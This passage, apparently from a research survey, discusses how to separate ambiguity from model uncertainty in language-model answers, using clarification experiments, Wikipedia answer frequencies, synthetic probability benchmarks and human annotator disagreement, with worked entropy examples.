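GPT-4o's entropy fell by 46.5% in physics and 60% in chemistry, as much as one would expect from resolving a serious ambiguity. Some of the fall probably comes from choosing questions with high entropy, because a second set of answers would tend to vary less by chance alone. Supplying a passage on an unrelated concept would have shown how much. This selection effect could hardly explain the rise in accuracy from 30% to 72%, though.

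Clarifications didn't separate the causes cleanly either. Nan and colleagues had a model sort uncertain AmbigQA questions by likely cause, then added clarifications to all of them. Llama's entropy fell by 37% on questions labelled ambiguous and by 24% on those labelled as knowledge gaps. GPT-3.5's fell by 42% and 30%. The effect on knowledge gaps was about two-thirds as large as the effect on ambiguous questions, though the paper's introduction describes it as small. Some labels may be wrong, or a clarification may contain a useful fact. For example, "The prime minister in January, before Borden resigned" both narrows the question and supplies a fact that helps answer it.

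This overlap can also cause errors in clarification ensembling. Suppose one "clarification" of the flashlight question mentions that batteries store chemical energy and another only rephrases the question. The model gives one answer with probability 1 after the first and splits evenly between two answers after the second. The entropy of the pooled distribution is 0.81 bits and the average entropy is 0.50 bits, so the method attributes 0.31 bits to ambiguity even though the question is unambiguous.

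An experimenter can separate the effects by testing four versions of each question, with neither addition, only the fact, only the detail, or both. For the Canadian question, the fact would be the full dates of both terms of office, and the detail would be the month. If the model still splits its answers when given the dates, but gives a consistent answer when also given the month, the remaining uncertainty came from the question. An unrelated fact and an irrelevant detail of the same length would serve as controls.

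### Answer frequencies as the standard

To check whether a model is as uncertain as it should be, a researcher needs to know how uncertain a good predictor would be. *The Illusion of Certainty* (Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues, 2025) estimated this from Wikipedia by counting how often each correct answer appears together with key words from the question. For "What is one essential component of the fire triangle?", the counts were 31 for heat, 32 for fuel and 25 for oxygen, which gives probabilities of 35%, 36% and 29%. The paper did this for 468 questions based on MAQA, a collection of questions with several correct answers, and 2,553 based on AmbigQA.

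The model uncertainty for each question is then the divergence from the Wikipedia distribution to the distribution of the model's own answers, grouped by meaning. Tomov and colleagues measured how often a score correctly ranks two questions by this divergence, where 0.5 is chance. These are the results for Gemma 3 12B before instruction training, along with the disagreement among Gemma, Llama and Qwen:

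| Score | TriviaQA, one correct answer | MAQA questions | AmbigQA questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy of Gemma's answers | 0.91 | 0.55 | 0.66 |
| Disagreement among three models | 0.85 | 0.51 | 0.58 |

They also prove that no function of a model's predictions alone can distinguish model uncertainty from data uncertainty. This generalizes the "bank" example, in which the predictions are identical but the true answers differ. TriviaQA is also an imperfect control, since Staliūnaitė and colleagues estimate that about 16% of its questions are ambiguous.

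A more serious weakness is that the Wikipedia standard can attribute model uncertainty to someone who knows every correct answer. Someone who knows all three components of the fire triangle can answer "heat" every time and always be right. By Tomov and colleagues' measure, which assigns at least 1% probability to answers never given, this person has about 1.9 nats of model uncertainty. Models gave the same answer nearly every time after instruction training, and Tomov and colleagues treat this as a failure to represent the true distribution. It could equally be a habit of picking one good answer. The MAQA questions are also not missing any detail that an experimenter could supply, so they test variety in correct answers and provide little evidence about the kind of ambiguity that a context sweep resolves. *MAQA* (2024) found that having several correct answers harmed uncertainty scores much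 more on its own questions than on AmbigQA, where most questions call for a single answer.

Tomov and colleagues defend corpus counts by arguing that a model with unlimited training data would learn the frequencies in that data. They got similar distributions from two other text collections, so the counts are fairly stable, but the counts only measure how often people write about each answer. They acknowledge that nobody has shown that language models approach these frequencies as their training data grows.

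With invented data, researchers can calculate the true probability of an outcome instead of estimating it. *ProbabilityBench* (Dai, Tang and colleagues, 2026) uses programs to generate peer reviews, company credit reports and audits for secret messages, with a fixed rule for each outcome. A model reads a memo that leaves out some of the facts in the rule, and the researchers calculate the probability of the outcome given the facts in the memo. One credit memo describes a healthcare business with strong cash flow in a shrinking economy, and the true probability of default is 12.3%. The benchmark has three levels of difficulty, and the harder levels leave out more information.

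This comes close to an ideal context sweep, because the data uncertainty is known at every level and the model's error can be measured directly. Dai and colleagues compared 16 models, showing each one 25 memos with their outcomes before asking it to judge a new memo. GPT-5.6 Terra had the smallest average error on peer review, and Sonnet 5.5 had the smallest on the other two subjects. Part of every model's error is unavoidable, because even an ideal learner couldn't work out the exact rule from 25 examples. The memos are also lists of stated facts, so a model could do well on them and still miss a vague pronoun or an unstated year.

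### Human disagreement as the standard

Unlike data uncertainty in general, ambiguity depends on what a competent reader would accept, so the obvious test is to ask readers. If half of them think "Two people are dancing in the street" entails "People are celebrating" and half call the relation neutral, a good model should perhaps split its probability too. *Structurally Separated Uncertainty in Supervised Latent Variable Models* (2026) takes the spread of annotators' labels as the true distribution for two of its datasets, and uses corpus counts for its MAQA questions. The resulting entropies are in the same units, but the first kind measures how people judge a text and the second measures how often an answer appears in the corpus.

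Dai and colleagues object that reference probabilities from people rest on a limited number of labels and can change with the annotators' instructions. They cite ChaosNLI, a collection of sentence pairs with repeated human labels for inference, as an example. Small samples tend to understate ambiguity. If 80% of readers would choose one label and 20% another, the true entropy is 0.72 bits, but the average entropy measured from five readers is only 0.55 bits. About a third of the time, all five agree and the item looks perfectly clear.

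Careless answers have the opposite effect, making an item look more uncertain than it is. Suppose every attentive reader agrees that a pair is a contradiction, but 10% of annotators click one of the three labels at random. The item then appears to have 0.42 bits of uncertainty. A model that is rightly certain would look overconfident by this standard, and adding more annotators of the same kind wouldn't reduce the error.

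Differences in knowledge are harder to deal with. People who don't speak Swahili might split evenly on whether "kichwa" means head or tail because they don't know the word, not because it is ambiguous. Kaplan's readers also differed widely in how many senses they ruled out when given the same words. Pooled labels can't show whether individual readers were unsure or were each certain but disagreed with one another. Agreement can be misleading too, because readers may all settle on the most familiar meaning without noticing another. Nan and colleagues called even AmbigQA's labels subjective and did not use them to check their own sorting of questions.

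Sampling people's guesses at the next word of a text raises a further problem because so many words are possible. A word that 1% of readers would choose is missing from a sample of 40 readers about two-thirds of the time, so the sample makes the text look more predictable than it is. Readers also guess the word they expect, while a language model is trained to predict the word a writer chose, which may be deliberately surprising. A model could therefore match the writers' word frequencies perfectly and still differ from the readers' guesses.

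For next-word prediction, the words that writers actually used are the better standard. Judging ambiguity requires people, but a single round of labels is weak evidence. A stronger design would use pairs like those of Goloburda and colleagues. Researchers would first give annotators any background facts they need and ask them to mark every answer they find acceptable, with a few obvious items mixed in to catch careless annotators. They would then reveal the missing detail and ask again. Disagreement that disappears at that point is good evidence of ambiguity, and researchers can compare it with the change in a model's uncertainty.
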